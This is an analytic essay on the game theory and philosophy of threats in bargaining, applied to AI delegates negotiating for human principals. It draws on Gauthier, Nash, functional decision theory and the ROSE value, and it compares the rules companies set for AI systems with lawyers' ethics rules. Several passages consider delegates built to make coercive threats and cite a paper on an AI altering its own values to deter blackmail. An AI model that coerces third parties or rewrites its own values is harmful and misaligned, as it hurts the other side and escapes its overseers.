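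Whether a policy of threatening is worthwhile depends on whose gains the delegate counts. In the price-cutting example, one firm collects the gains and pays for the failures, though Gauthier has "the firm, or its officers" judging the policy, and officers on a bonus may judge it differently from the owners. The problem is sharper when one vendor supplies the same delegate to many customers. Suppose that 100 of them each have a lane dispute, and 80 threats succeed and 20 fail. Together the customers are 240 better off, but if Ann is one of the 20, she has 2 where she could have had 6. From her position, the threat fails just as it did when she acted alone, because other people's successes don't make up for her loss.

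The vendor could fix this with something like insurance. If each of the 80 winners pays 1 into a fund, the fund can give each of the 20 losers 4. The winners end up with 9, and the losers with the 6 they would have had without threats. A slightly larger payment would leave every customer better off. Without such a fund, the delegate should count only the gains of the principal who will bear the loss.

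None of this helps Bob, who gets 3 when the lane decays. Finkelstein raised a similar problem about police officers who threaten to shoot fleeing suspects. Even if the practice stops many others from running away, she argued, that is a poor justification for shooting a particular suspect, because it treats him as an example to others. Gauthier set morality aside, so her objection doesn't refute him. But a firm whose delegate wrecked Bob's road would not satisfy him by saying how many other people had given in.

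### Is a chance of success worth paying for?

Finkelstein thought that Gauthier should have drawn his line between commitments with certain benefits and commitments with risky ones. In her example, Clarence's field is twice the size of Doreen's, so Doreen won't plow it in exchange for help with her own. She will agree to a coin toss. If Clarence wins, she helps him, and he has to help her whether he wins or loses. Finkelstein argued that Clarence should still help if he loses, because he received what he bargained for, a 50 per cent chance of Doreen's help.

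By the same reasoning, a threatener whose threat has failed still gained a better chance of success by making it. Finkelstein proposed weighing that gain against the full loss from carrying out the threat. The 1984 calculation multiplied the loss by the probability of having to carry out the threat, but once the threat has failed, the loss is certain.

Finkelstein illustrated the difference with Abigail, who wants Burt not to apply for a job and threatens to tell his wife that he is having an affair. Keeping Burt out is worth $1,000 to Abigail. Telling his wife would cost Abigail $300, since she is the one he is having the affair with. The threat lowers the chance that he applies from 80 to 60 per cent, which is worth $200 to her. Under the 1984 rule, the expected cost is 60 per cent of $300, or $180, which is less than $200, so she should threaten him. Under Finkelstein's rule, the cost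 is the full $300, so she shouldn't.

Ann's threat to Bob also fails Finkelstein's rule. With an 80 per cent chance of success, the improved chance is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 she loses by letting the lane decay. If a decayed lane were worth 4 to her instead of 2, she would lose only 2, and the threat would pass. Threats pass the rule only if they are likely to work and the threatener would lose little by carrying them out. The rule can be applied to each threat separately, so it doesn't depend on a policy or on earlier threats having succeeded.

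The weak point of Finkelstein's argument is the idea that a chance is still a benefit after it has come to nothing. She compared it to being given a lottery ticket, and pointed to courts that let patients recover damages when negligence has cost them a chance of getting better. Those examples show that a chance is worth having beforehand, but a losing ticket is worth nothing after the draw, and Ann, left with 2, gets nothing from having had an 80 per cent chance. Gauthier's comparison with the actual outcome seems better on this point. Finkelstein did see that her argument could be reversed, because anyone who finds it absurd to keep a commitment after a lost gamble may start to wonder why the Florida farmer should keep his after a successful one.

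### Can the delegate stick to it?

Vorobej had objected to Gauthier's 1984 theory on the grounds that, after an attack, it pays to become someone who doesn't retaliate. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality, and the Practical Duties of Agents*, MacIntosh (2013) applies this objection to the 1994 theory and argues that it undermines promises as well as threats. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer does best to form a new intention not to return the help. The neighbour can foresee this, so he doesn't help. If MacIntosh is right, Gauthier's test leaves a rational agent with neither threats nor assurances, as the orthodox theory did.

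In correspondence that MacIntosh describes, Gauthier replied that an agent whose commitments lapse like this would not be deliberating in the way that serves her best, since others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agreed, but he thought this only showed what the theory would need to achieve. As long as the farmer judges his intentions by the same desires, the best intention for him to have will change after his neighbour has helped.

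The objection matters to anyone who builds a delegate on a language model. A delegate that reconsiders at every step what would serve Ann best will drop a failed threat, which she may welcome, but it will also break its promises once the other side has performed. The builder has to limit this reconsideration if others are to trust the delegate's promises. If the limit applies to all commitments alike, the delegate will also carry out every failed threat. The builder needs to include Gauthier's distinction explicitly, so that the delegate checks whether making a commitment has left Ann better off before deciding whether to honour it, but doesn't consider whether breaking it would benefit her even more.

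Kroon rejected a different assumption of Gauthier's, that a rational agent can't intend what she believes she will have no reason to do. He thought anger makes this possible. When she imagines an enemy destroying what she cares about most, she finds that she wants revenge, and in that state she decides to retaliate even though she knows that retaliating would be senseless. She can use this knowledge of herself to deter the enemy, who also knows that people are like this. If deterrence fails and she retaliates, she acts irrationally, and Kroon regarded her as unlucky compared with an identical agent whose threat had worked.

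Kroon's agent never has to be certain to retaliate, and Ann doesn't need certainty either. But the account doesn't fit bargaining on someone else's behalf well. Kroon conceded that anger is a less reliable guide when the victim is a friend or an ally, which he thought had always weakened the American promise to avenge Western Europe. A delegate is always in that position. Ann would have to deliberately give it a tendency to retaliate, so she could hardly call it bad luck if it did.

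### The threats Gauthier gives up

Gauthier admitted that an agent who is rational in his sense can't make an apocalyptic threat, even when it would save her from serious misfortune. MacIntosh raised this objection using the case of nuclear deterrence, where an agent who refuses to threaten avoids a very unlikely disaster by accepting one that is practically certain. Gauthier knew that he could get around this problem by going back to his old theory, but then he would have to endorse carrying out a threat even when the agent knows that doing so leads to ruin. He concluded that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's life will look best from every point in time.

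The restriction applies only to what a deliberating agent can sincerely intend, so a principal can get around it by installing a delegate that never reconsiders. Finkelstein accepted that the 1984 calculation is right for someone who can commit herself in advance like this. Gauthier's argument then no longer rules out apocalyptic threats, and Ann has to decide for herself whether to forbid them. She has a strong reason to, because her delegate may make the same threat many times. A threat that fails one time in a thousand may look safe to someone who makes it once, but a delegate that makes it in a thousand separate negotiations has a 63 per cent chance of having to carry it out at least once.

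## Keep threats out of bargaining: agreements that give coercion no weight

Gauthier's 1994 test limits the threats that Ann's delegate can make and carry out. But if Ann can hurt Bob and both of them know it, she may get better terms in an ordinary deal without voicing or carrying out a threat. Gauthier thought a rational bargain should ignore this kind of power, but many game theorists think it can't.

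### How the power to hurt changes the price

Ann and Bob now run firms that can do a deal worth 100. If they reach no deal, each gets 20, and these payoffs, (20, 20), are called the *disagreement point*. A deal gains them 60 in total. If they split that gain equally, each ends up with 20 + 30 = 50.

Now suppose Ann can make Bob lose 40 at a cost of 10 to herself, for example by running a smear campaign among his customers. If talks break down and she does it, she ends up with 10 and Bob with −20. Agreeing is now worth 110 to them in total, because it also avoids the fight. They split that equally, so Ann gets 10 + 55 = 65 and Bob gets −20 + 55 = 35. Ann has gained 15 at Bob's expense without carrying out the threat.

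Nash allowed for this effect in his 1953 theory. In his model, each side first chooses what it will do if talks fail and has to stick to that choice, and then they bargain from the resulting disagreement point. When they can divide the money however they like, Ann's share is

50 + (Ann's disagreement payoff − Bob's disagreement payoff) / 2.

A threat therefore raises her share by half the difference between what Bob would lose and what she would lose if she carried it out, here (40 − 10) / 2 = 15. A threat that would hurt her more than it would hurt Bob would lower her share. Such a threat could still work on the lane, but here Bob can bargain over what avoiding the fight is worth to each of them.

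The formula also puts no limit on how much harm it counts. If Ann could make Bob lose 400 at the same cost to herself, her share would be 245. Bob would have to give up the whole value of the deal and pay her another 145, provided he had that much.

In a 1950 paper, Nash derived his solution in two ways, from a list of properties that any solution should have and from a model of the negotiation. Neither explains why Ann would carry out her threat. Once talks have failed, she gets 20 if she drops the matter and 10 if she hurts Bob. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) strengthened the case for Nash's solution and extended the reasoning to parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts. They consider enforcing threats much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off setting. Even in a single deal, Ann can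 bind herself to her threat, as Nash assumed, by sending a delegate that always strikes when talks fail.

### Paying for weapons that nobody uses

Bob can do the same arithmetic. Imagine that either of them can acquire the ability to make the other lose 40, at a cost of 10 when used, by spending 5 beforehand. If both do, the disagreement point is (−30, −30), they split the 100 equally again, and each is out of pocket by 5. With Ann's payoff first, the possibilities are:

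| | Bob unarmed | Bob armed |
|---|---|---|
| Ann unarmed | 50, 50 | 35, 60 |
| Ann armed | 60, 35 | 45, 45 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets 10 more by arming, and the same is true for him. So both arm and end up with 45 each instead of 50, having spent a tenth of the deal's value on weapons that cancel out and that they never use. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. It is one reason even a tough bargainer might want a rule against threats that applied to everybody.

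### Where should the bargaining start?

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to derive moral rules from the agreements that rational, self-interested people would make. He rejected two accounts of where their bargaining starts. The game theorist John Harsanyi started from the threat point, which here is (10, −20). The economist James Buchanan started from what would happen if each side did the best it could without an agreement. Gauthier started from what each side would have if nobody had made themselves better off by making someone else worse off.

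Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints*, quotes Gauthier's reason, that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Gauthier's own rule for dividing gains shows why the starting point matters. Each side claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the start, and in a simple case like this they settle where both receive the same proportion of the gain they claimed. If they start from (20, 20), each claims 80, a gain of 60, and a 50/50 split gives each half of that gain. If they start from (10, −20), Ann can claim 120 and Bob 90, so both claim a gain of 110, and a 65/35 split gives each half of it. Nash's rule gives the same splits in both cases, so only the choice of starting point protects Bob.

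To decide whether Ann has made Bob worse off, Gauthier asked how Bob would have done if she had not been there. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) works through his example of two people who fish the same river, one of whom dumps waste upstream of the other. Suppose Ann is upstream, and dumping saves her 10 and costs Bob 40. She isn't threatening him, since she would dump anyway. If they negotiate the deal worth 100 from Buchanan's starting point, where Ann has 30 and Bob has −20, she gets 75 and he gets 25. Gauthier would have Ann pay for a cleaner method, because dumping costs Bob more than it saves her, and they would split the deal 50/50. If dumping saved her 50, she could go on doing it, but she would owe Bob 40 in compensation.

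Gauthier didn't want to cancel every advantage. He imagined sixteen castaways on separate islands who differ in strength, intelligence, energy and what their islands provide, and he held that nobody had a duty to even out these differences. If Ann could earn 40 on her own and Bob only 10, they would again split the deal 65/35. Gauthier would accept those figures here, but not if they came from Ann's power to hurt Bob.

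Ann's threat to let the lane decay may pass the same test. If she had never lived there, Bob would have had to maintain the whole road himself, so stopping work withdraws a benefit without leaving him worse off than he would be in her absence. Digging up the road would leave him worse off than that. A delegate that follows Gauthier could still make some threats that would be bad for both sides if carried out, so a principal who forbids all such threats is stricter than Gauthier.

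The choice of theory matters more when the parties' power to hurt each other is more unequal. In a much-discussed example, two neighbours, Matthew and Luke, play musical instruments within earshot of each other, and Luke minds more than Matthew when both play at once. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Nash's formula gives Matthew 93 per cent of the playing time, while Gauthier's gives him 56 per cent.

### Would Bob keep a deal that he made under threat?

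Gauthier imagined a society of masters and slaves. The masters have to pay for chains and guards, and the slaves have to live with them. Everyone would seem to gain if the slaves agreed to keep working and the masters got rid of the chains and guards. But Gauthier pointed out, in a passage discussed in *Exchanges with and without the sword* (Meadowcroft, 2023), that real slaves would walk away as soon as the chains and guards were gone, because only force had made them accept the terms.

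Extortion between firms works the same way. Suppose there is no joint deal, Bob has 20, and Ann threatens to make him lose 40 unless he pays her 15 a year. He pays, because that leaves him with 5 instead of −20. If Ann loses the ability to hurt him, he has no reason to keep paying. She therefore has to maintain that ability, and the cost comes out of the 15.

The argument is weaker when a threat only worsens Bob's terms in a deal he wants anyway. At 65/35, he gets 35, more than the 20 he would have had if he had never met Ann. If she loses her weapon halfway through, he will press for 50/50, but if she refuses and he has no other partner, he is better off staying, so the deal could last for years.

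Gauthier called people *broadly compliant* if they will keep any agreement that leaves them better off than if nobody cooperated, and *narrowly compliant* if they will keep only agreements that are nearly fair and waste little. He thought rational people would be narrowly compliant, because otherwise others would exploit them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians, who like Gauthier base morality or government on a mutually beneficial agreement, hold that a contract can secure cooperation only if its starting point and procedures are fair.

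A narrowly compliant delegate would turn down 35 on Bob's behalf and leave him with 20, or with −20 if Ann struck. This policy is good for Bob if Ann knows about it before she arms herself, which is the idea behind threat-resistant delegates, but it leaves him worse off if she finds out afterwards.

### Why should the strong disarm?

Buchanan thought agreements reflect the power people bring to them. If some people can kill others, he argued, both sides can gain from something like a slave contract, which spares the weak from death and saves everyone the effort of attack and defence. He called slavery self-evidently unfair, but he wanted a theory that could explain bad institutions as well as good ones, since he thought most institutions were bad.

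He replied to Gauthier in "The Gauthier Enterprise" (Social Philosophy & Policy, 1988). He argued that to call a slave coerced, we have to compare the slave's position with some feasible independent life, and no such life is feasible while the master is there. By the same reasoning, (20, 20) isn't feasible for Ann and Bob as long as Ann can hurt Bob. The game theorist Ken Binmore also held that people have to bargain from the existing balance of power, and that a social contract lasts only if everyone does best by keeping to it when the others do.

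Uzan-Milofsky has two other objections to Gauthier. His bargainers don't threaten each other because he assumes that they all need one another about equally and that none of them would put the deal at risk. She finds this hard to reconcile with real cases, where one side often needs the deal far more. She also thinks his argument is circular, because he uses his rule for dividing the gains to defend the fair starting point, but the bargainers need a starting point before they can use the rule.

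Koons (1994) treated the definition of fairness as essentially a coordination problem, like choosing which side of the road to drive on, and criticised Gauthier's starting point on that basis. If he is right, several starting points might work as long as everybody uses the same one. For people who build delegates, using a shared starting point may matter more than using the philosophically best one. If Ann's delegate starts from what each firm earns today, and Bob's starts from what each would earn if the other had never existed, they can fail to agree even if both are fair-minded.

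On Gauthier's view, Ann should give up the extra 15 because of what she gains from cooperation in general. If she regularly profits at other people's expense, they will have little reason to accept her as a partner, so she has to weigh what she can extort against what she would gain from willing partners. In the deal worth 100, fair terms give her 50 and no deal gives her 20, so she has a good reason to accept fair terms.

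He admitted that this reason might not always apply. His theory required people to start from a fair position only if both sides would still gain from cooperating. If Ann could end up with 55 by taking from Bob by force, a fair share of 50 would leave her worse off, and Gauthier couldn't call it irrational for her to keep her weapons. His theory gives the least protection to people who can be robbed outright, and it works best between parties who need each other's willing effort, as most firms do when they trade.

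Buchanan seems right about what Bob will sign while Ann can hurt him, and Gauthier seems right that Bob won't stick to the deal afterwards if it leaves him worse off than having no dealings with her. Meadowcroft would add a right of exit to Buchanan's theory, to distinguish agreements people are free to leave from those maintained by force. In a commercial contract, this right can be a termination clause. It would end the extortion at 15 a year, because Bob would leave, but it wouldn't correct the 65/35 split, because he would still prefer 35 to 20.

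### Rules for AI models and rules for lawyers

The company behind a principal's delegate may already have made part of this choice for her. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that asks them to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests, and not to harm or deceive third parties on behalf of the people they work for. Anthropic also doesn't let businesses that deploy Claude turn it against their own users, for example by manipulating them with threats. Because Bob is the other side and not a user, he has to rely on the more general standards. The constitution also has a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Blackmail isn't on that list, so Claude has to judge whether a harsh message to Bob goes too far.

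OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. In the 2025 editions, the company told its models to obey the law whatever their users wanted, which rules out extortion, and let developers and users direct the models within limits set by the company. Ann's smear campaign would probably be illegal if the claims were false. She would have much more say over a lawful threat, such as threatening to cancel all her orders from Bob's firm at a loss to her own.

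Lawyers have worked under similar limits for decades. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, forbid lawyers to use methods that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. The association's 1969 code also barred threats of criminal charges made solely to gain an advantage in a civil case. The association left that ban out of the Model Rules in 1983, and in 1992 its ethics committee concluded that such a threat could be proper if the criminal matter was related to the client's civil claim, both were well founded, and the lawyer did not claim improper influence over the prosecution. California still forbids lawyers to threaten criminal, administrative or disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

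These rules depend on what a lawyer threatens to do and why, not on whether carrying out the threat would leave her side worse off. She may threaten a well-founded lawsuit that would lose her client money, which is a threat in Gauthier's sense, but not a baseless one, even if her client would enjoy it. She can usually judge what she is threatening and why without knowing either side's payoffs, so a delegate would find a rule of this kind easier to follow than one based on how much the retaliating side would lose.

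Lawyers also have the advantage of shared rules, which Ann's delegate may lack. When her lawyer gives up a tactic under those rules, she can expect Bob's lawyer to have given it up too, because either can report the other for a breach. Anthropic's rules apply only to Anthropic's models, so Bob can choose a model from a developer with looser rules or train an open-weight model to threaten.

### What it costs to disarm alone

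In the table of armed and unarmed bargainers, forbidding Ann's delegate to make threats leaves her 10 worse off whether or not Bob's delegate threatens. If Bob's delegate may threaten, she gets 35 instead of the 45 she would get by arming as well. If Bob's doesn't threaten either, she gets 50 instead of 60. Her delegate can still walk away, use a better offer from somebody else, or warn Bob of what she would do anyway, but it has lost one source of leverage.

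She may recover the loss through the partners she attracts. Compared with no deal, a deal on fair terms brings her 30 more, and threatening an unarmed partner into a deal brings her 40 more after the price of the weapon. If more than a quarter of the firms she could deal with refuse to negotiate with a delegate that makes threats, she does better with one that doesn't, since three quarters of 40 is 30. Gauthier relied on this kind of exclusion, but Uzan-Milofsky complains that he never explained how people would manage it or what it would cost. A buyer with ten possible suppliers can easily exclude a bully, but Bob can't do that to the only other person on his lane.

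Ann could also make her restraint conditional. Gauthier's ideal agents limit themselves only when they expect others to do the same, and he assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions fairly well but not perfectly. Apply this to delegates that look at each other before deciding whether to arm. Let *r* be the share of delegates that disarm for their own kind, while the rest always arm. Let *p* be the chance that two conditional delegates recognise each other, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes an armed delegate for its own kind. Compared with the 45 that everybody gets when both sides arm, a conditional delegate gains 5*rp* on average from recognising its own kind and loses 10(1 − *r*)*q* to impostors. A delegate that always arms gains 15*rq* by fooling conditional ones. Conditional restraint is therefore the better policy when

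*p* / *q* > 3 + 2(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If half of all delegates are conditional, they have to recognise each other at least five times as often as an impostor fools them, and at least 21 times as often if only a tenth are. The first builders to adopt such a policy therefore need much better ways of inspecting delegates than those who join later. Uzan-Milofsky thought Gauthier assumed a lot in supposing that people could read each other like this. Delegates are easier to inspect than people, though.

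However, Bob learns nothing about Ann herself by inspecting her delegate. If her delegate never threatens but Bob knows that she will start the smear campaign if talks fail, the disagreement point is still (10, −20), and he may still settle for 35. A lawyer's restraint has the same limit, because the client can make the threat herself. Ann can solve this problem by signing a contract, before talks begin, to pay Bob a forfeit if she or anyone acting for her retaliates. With a forfeit of 15, retaliation would leave each of them with −5, and they would be back to splitting the deal 50/50. With a larger forfeit, the threat would lower her own share. This works only if a court would enforce the forfeit and Bob can prove who was behind the smears.

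## Refuse to give in: threat-resistant delegates

A rule against coercion protects Bob only if Ann's delegate follows it. Bob can protect himself without her agreement by sending a delegate that won't give in to threats. If Ann can see that his delegate will ignore her threat to let the lane decay, she does better to make no threat and maintain it alone, which gives Bob 10 instead of 8.

Gauthier raised this possibility in 1994 but did not pursue it. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made resistance to blackmail part of a general theory of how to make decisions.

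### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Most people who receive a threat compare what will happen if they give in with what will happen if they don't. *Causal decision theory* generalizes this comparison into the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best consequences from now on. Yudkowsky and Soares objected that other people often act on predictions of what an agent will do, and that an agent who follows this rule is easy to exploit. Under their alternative, *functional decision theory*, the agent asks which result of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, including effects that come through other people's predictions of that procedure.

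They compared the agent and a good predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. In the same way, a good prediction matches the decision it predicts, so an agent who imagines deciding differently should also imagine that the predictor had expected that different decision.

A case invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difference this makes. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a ride to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies 99 per cent of the time. A causal decision theorist will see no reason to pay once she is safe, so she can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves her there. A functional decision theorist would pay, so she can promise honestly and gets the ride. Once in the city,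 she is in the same position as Gauthier's farmer, who has already received his neighbour's help. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among their forerunners, but their agent doesn't need to have made a commitment. She acts as she would have committed herself to act if she had thought of it in time.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had developed a closely related theory, *updateless decision theory*. An updateless agent works out the complete plan that would look best if she did not yet know which situation she was in. She follows that plan even if what she learns makes another act look better. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses between whole plans. Under both theories, Bob treats "give in when threatened" as one line in his plan and judges it partly by how many threats it will attract.

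### How often refusal has to work

Yudkowsky and Soares tested their theory on a case they called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and her target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program herself. Publication would cost each of them $1 million. She can perfectly predict what the target will do, and she runs the program only if she expects the target to pay.

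A causal decision theorist who receives the letter pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer knows this, so he sends the letter. A functional decision theorist compares policies, and she refuses to pay because a policy of paying would lead her to receive the letter and lose $1,000, while a policy of refusing means she never receives it.

Real blackmailers make mistakes, so Yudkowsky and Soares also considered one who, 0.09 per cent of the time, wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, still less than the $1,000 demanded. Their agent refuses even with the letter in her hand, knowing that this blackmailer has misjudged her and that she is about to lose $1 million. But if the error rate is above 0.1 per cent, paying is the cheaper policy and she pays, so the theory doesn't require her to refuse every threat.

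The same comparison works for any threat. Refusing is better than giving in if it cuts the number of threats to less than a certain fraction of what it would otherwise be. That fraction is the loss from giving in divided by the loss from the threatened harm. For the blackmail letter, it is one in a thousand. On the lane, Bob loses 2 by giving in and 7 if the lane decays, so the fraction is 2/7, and refusal has to deter more than 5/7 of threats. Small demands backed by catastrophic threats are the hardest to refuse, because refusal has to deter almost all of them.

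These calculations assume that Ann takes Bob's policy into account and has not already bound herself to threaten him whatever it is. They also apply only to harms that somebody arranges because Bob might give in, not to a rolling boulder or a landlord's bill.

### Does the delegate need the theory?

Bob can get most of the benefit without settling which decision theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would pay for the chance to commit in advance to refusing threats. Sending a delegate gives a principal that chance, so whatever she thinks about decision theory, she may send one that refuses threats.

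The theories still recommend different delegates in some cases. Suppose Ann studied Bob last month, concluded that he would give in, and prepared her threat. A causal decision theorist would see no point in refusing her now, since refusing can't change her conclusion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, causal decision theory advises an agent to change how she decides in future cases but not in those already under way. A delegate built on that advice would resist new threateners but give in to those who had done their research before it was built. A delegate that used functional decision theory would refuse both, and it could also work out how to respond to kinds of threat that its instructions didn't mention.

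A builder can also change what the delegate values. If Bob's delegate values giving in to a threat at 1 instead of 8, it will prefer a decayed lane, which is worth 3. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an advanced AI that publicly changes its own values in this way so that blackmailers leave it alone. The paper also notes that blackmail is hard to define. The AI would have to refuse to pay blackmailers but stay willing to pay some of its enemies to become allies.

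Letting other people read a delegate's code can attract demands as well as deter them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that trades shares and thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known for honesty and can read the AI's code demands money only if there is no scandal and the researcher predicts that the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the researcher predicts that it won't.

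An AI that chooses whichever action would be the best news will pay, because it can then conclude that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. This AI receives the demand 99.6 per cent of the time, whereas one that never pays receives it only when the scandal has already happened. The researcher isn't threatening anybody, but a threatener who could read the AI's code could tailor a demand to it in the same way. A principal who publishes her delegate's code therefore needs to be confident about how it will respond to demands that nobody has tried yet.

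### Giving in just often enough

A delegate that never gives in suffers the full harm whenever somebody threatens it by mistake. Yudkowsky proposed a milder rule for bargainers who disagree about what is fair, and others have applied it to threats.

Suppose one person proposes how to divide 10 and a second person accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. She thinks that 5 each is fair. If she accepts anything, the proposer will offer her 1 and keep 9. If she rejects everything below 5, she loses the deal whenever the proposer honestly thinks that 6 and 4 is fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she accepts an offer of 4 with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer can expect slightly less than the 5 he would get from a fair offer. She accepts an offer of 1 with a probability just under 5/9, which again leaves him expecting slightly less than 5. She refuses just often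 enough that unfair offers earn the proposer less than a fair one, so a proposer who honestly disagrees with her still gets a deal most of the time.

On the lane, Ann gets 10 if Bob gives in to her threat and 2 if he doesn't. If he gives in half the time, she can expect 6, the same as if she had not threatened him. So Bob gives in just under half the time. More generally, if a threatener gains *g* when the target gives in and loses *c* by carrying out the threat, the target can give in with any probability below

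*c* / (*g* + *c*).

Under this rule, the target gives in most often to the threats that would hurt the threatener most to carry out. Suppose Ann would lose 1,000 by carrying out a threat, as in Gauthier's apocalyptic case, and would gain 4 if it worked. Bob can then give in up to 250 times out of 251, because even a 1 in 251 chance of refusal cancels her expected gain. In the blackmail case, the target needs to refuse only slightly more than one letter in 1,001. She loses an average of about $2,000 per letter, compared with $1,000 if she always pays, so the rule is better than always paying if it deters more than about half of the blackmailers. Refusing every letter is better than always paying only if it deters more than 99.9 per cent of them.

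The table compares Bob's options on the lane, assuming that Ann always threatens him if he always gives in and that she always carries out a threat that fails.

| Bob's policy | His payoff when Ann threatens him | Share of threats it must deter to beat always giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Always give in | 8 | |
| Give in just under half the time | about 5.5 | more than 5/9 (56 per cent) |
| Never give in | 3 | more than 5/7 (71 per cent) |

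If a policy deters a share *d* of threats, Bob gets 10 from those and the payoff in the table from the rest. Never giving in is therefore worth 10*d* + 3(1 − *d*), and the milder rule is worth 10*d* + 5.5(1 − *d*). The milder rule is better if both deter the same share, but it leaves Ann only barely worse off for threatening, so she may try it if she slightly overestimates Bob's chance of giving in. If she threatens a delegate that never gives in, she loses 4. If the milder rule deters 60 per cent of threats, Bob averages 8.2, and never giving in is better only if it deters more than 74 per cent. Bob could also choose a policy in between, such as giving in one time in four. Ann then loses 2 on average by threatening, and the policy has to deter about 65 per cent of threats to beat always giving in.

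Bob needs to know Ann's payoffs to use the milder rule. If a decayed lane were worth 4 to her instead of 2, and Bob gave in half the time, she would get an average of 7 by threatening him, so she would do it. This gives her a reason to exaggerate how much retaliation would hurt her, so that he gives in more often. When Bob knows nothing about her payoffs, the safe policy is to refuse.

The rule also fails if the other side can make another offer after a refusal. A proposer dividing 10 can offer 1, keep 9 if the offer is accepted, and propose an equal split if it is refused, which gets him about 7.2 on average. Bob's delegate could treat every refusal as final, but it would then lose deals when the other side returned with a better offer for an honest reason, such as learning that the goods were worth more. It could instead reject all unfair opening offers and use the rule only when it was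 sure that an offer was the last one.

Bob must leave the decision to a random draw that he can't influence or repeat, as Ann must when she retaliates only some of the time. His delegate can publish the draw afterwards so that Ann can check it.

### A split that ignores the power to destroy

The milder rule starts from a fair division, but Ann and Bob may disagree about what is fair. Nash's formula gives Ann 65 of the 100 if she can hurt Bob, and Gauthier's gives her 50. The *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction), from the same circle of decision theorists, is an attempt to find a fair division that doesn't reward people for acquiring the power to hurt each other.

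The ROSE value is the average of two outcomes, one where Ann moves first and one where Bob does, as if a coin toss had decided the order. If Ann moves first, she chooses an action, and Bob responds in whatever way is best for him. She can pay him just enough to choose the response that makes their total as large as possible, and she keeps the rest. Given her action, her share is therefore the largest possible total minus the most that Bob could get for himself without the payment. If Bob moves first, his share is calculated in the same way.

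In the deal worth 100, each side gets 20 without an agreement. If Ann moves first, she offers Bob just over 20 and keeps almost 80. If Bob moves first, he keeps almost 80. Averaged over the two cases, each side gets 50.

Suppose Ann can also run the smear campaign, which costs her 10 and makes Bob lose 40. If she runs it whatever Bob does, the total falls from 100 to 50 and the most Bob can get for himself falls from 20 to −20. She can then extract 50 − (−20) = 70, less than the 80 she could extract without the campaign, so she doesn't run it and the split stays at 50/50. If the campaign made Bob lose 400, the total would be −310 and the most Bob could get would be −380. She could still extract only 70, because the harm lowers both figures by the same amount. Nash's formula would give her 245 with this larger campaign.

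But Ann's threat was to run the campaign only if talks failed. If she can bind herself to that before Bob responds, he gets −20 by refusing, so she can demand the whole 100 and he will accept 0. If Bob moves first, she has no reason to spend 10 on hurting him, and he keeps 80 and leaves her 20. Averaged over the two cases, Ann gets 60 and Bob gets 40. The rule therefore cuts her gain from the threat from 15 to 10. A more damaging campaign wouldn't raise her gain, because she can't demand more than the deal is worth.

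The rule's inventor reported this weakness and called the rule threat-resistant instead of threat-immune. It protects against harm inflicted regardless of what the target does, but a threat to punish only disobedience still gains the threatener something. The size of that gain depends on how much the threatener could get from the deal, not on how much the harm would hurt. The inventor proved that the rule is the only one with certain attractive properties in a simple case, where one side can do nothing except pay the other, but had no fully satisfactory proof for the general case. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions. The inventor later described a different candidate that deals with conditional threats, but said it needed much more work.

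Most threats a delegate meets will be conditional, so Bob shouldn't rely on the ROSE value alone. He could treat 50/50 as the fair split, on Gauthier's grounds or any others, and combine it with the milder rule. If Ann demands 65 and would get 10 if her threat failed, Bob accepts with a probability just under 8/11 (about 73 per cent). She can then expect slightly less than 50 from the threat, so she would do better to offer a fair split.

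### Parfit's coconut

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), part of an argument with Gauthier, describes two people on a desert island who can't hide their dispositions from each other. One always carries out his threats and tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a *threat-ignorer*, someone who ignores all threats, and he does. The threatener knows this, so the threats should stop. But in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both to pieces unless he gets a coconut.

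Parfit thought it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but not to ignore this threat. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that the man need not refuse, since becoming a threat-ignorer had turned out to make his life worse. Parfit then changed the story so that being a threat-ignorer had already saved the man's life and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. On Gauthier's revised view, the man should still refuse, even though giving up one coconut would soon set him free.

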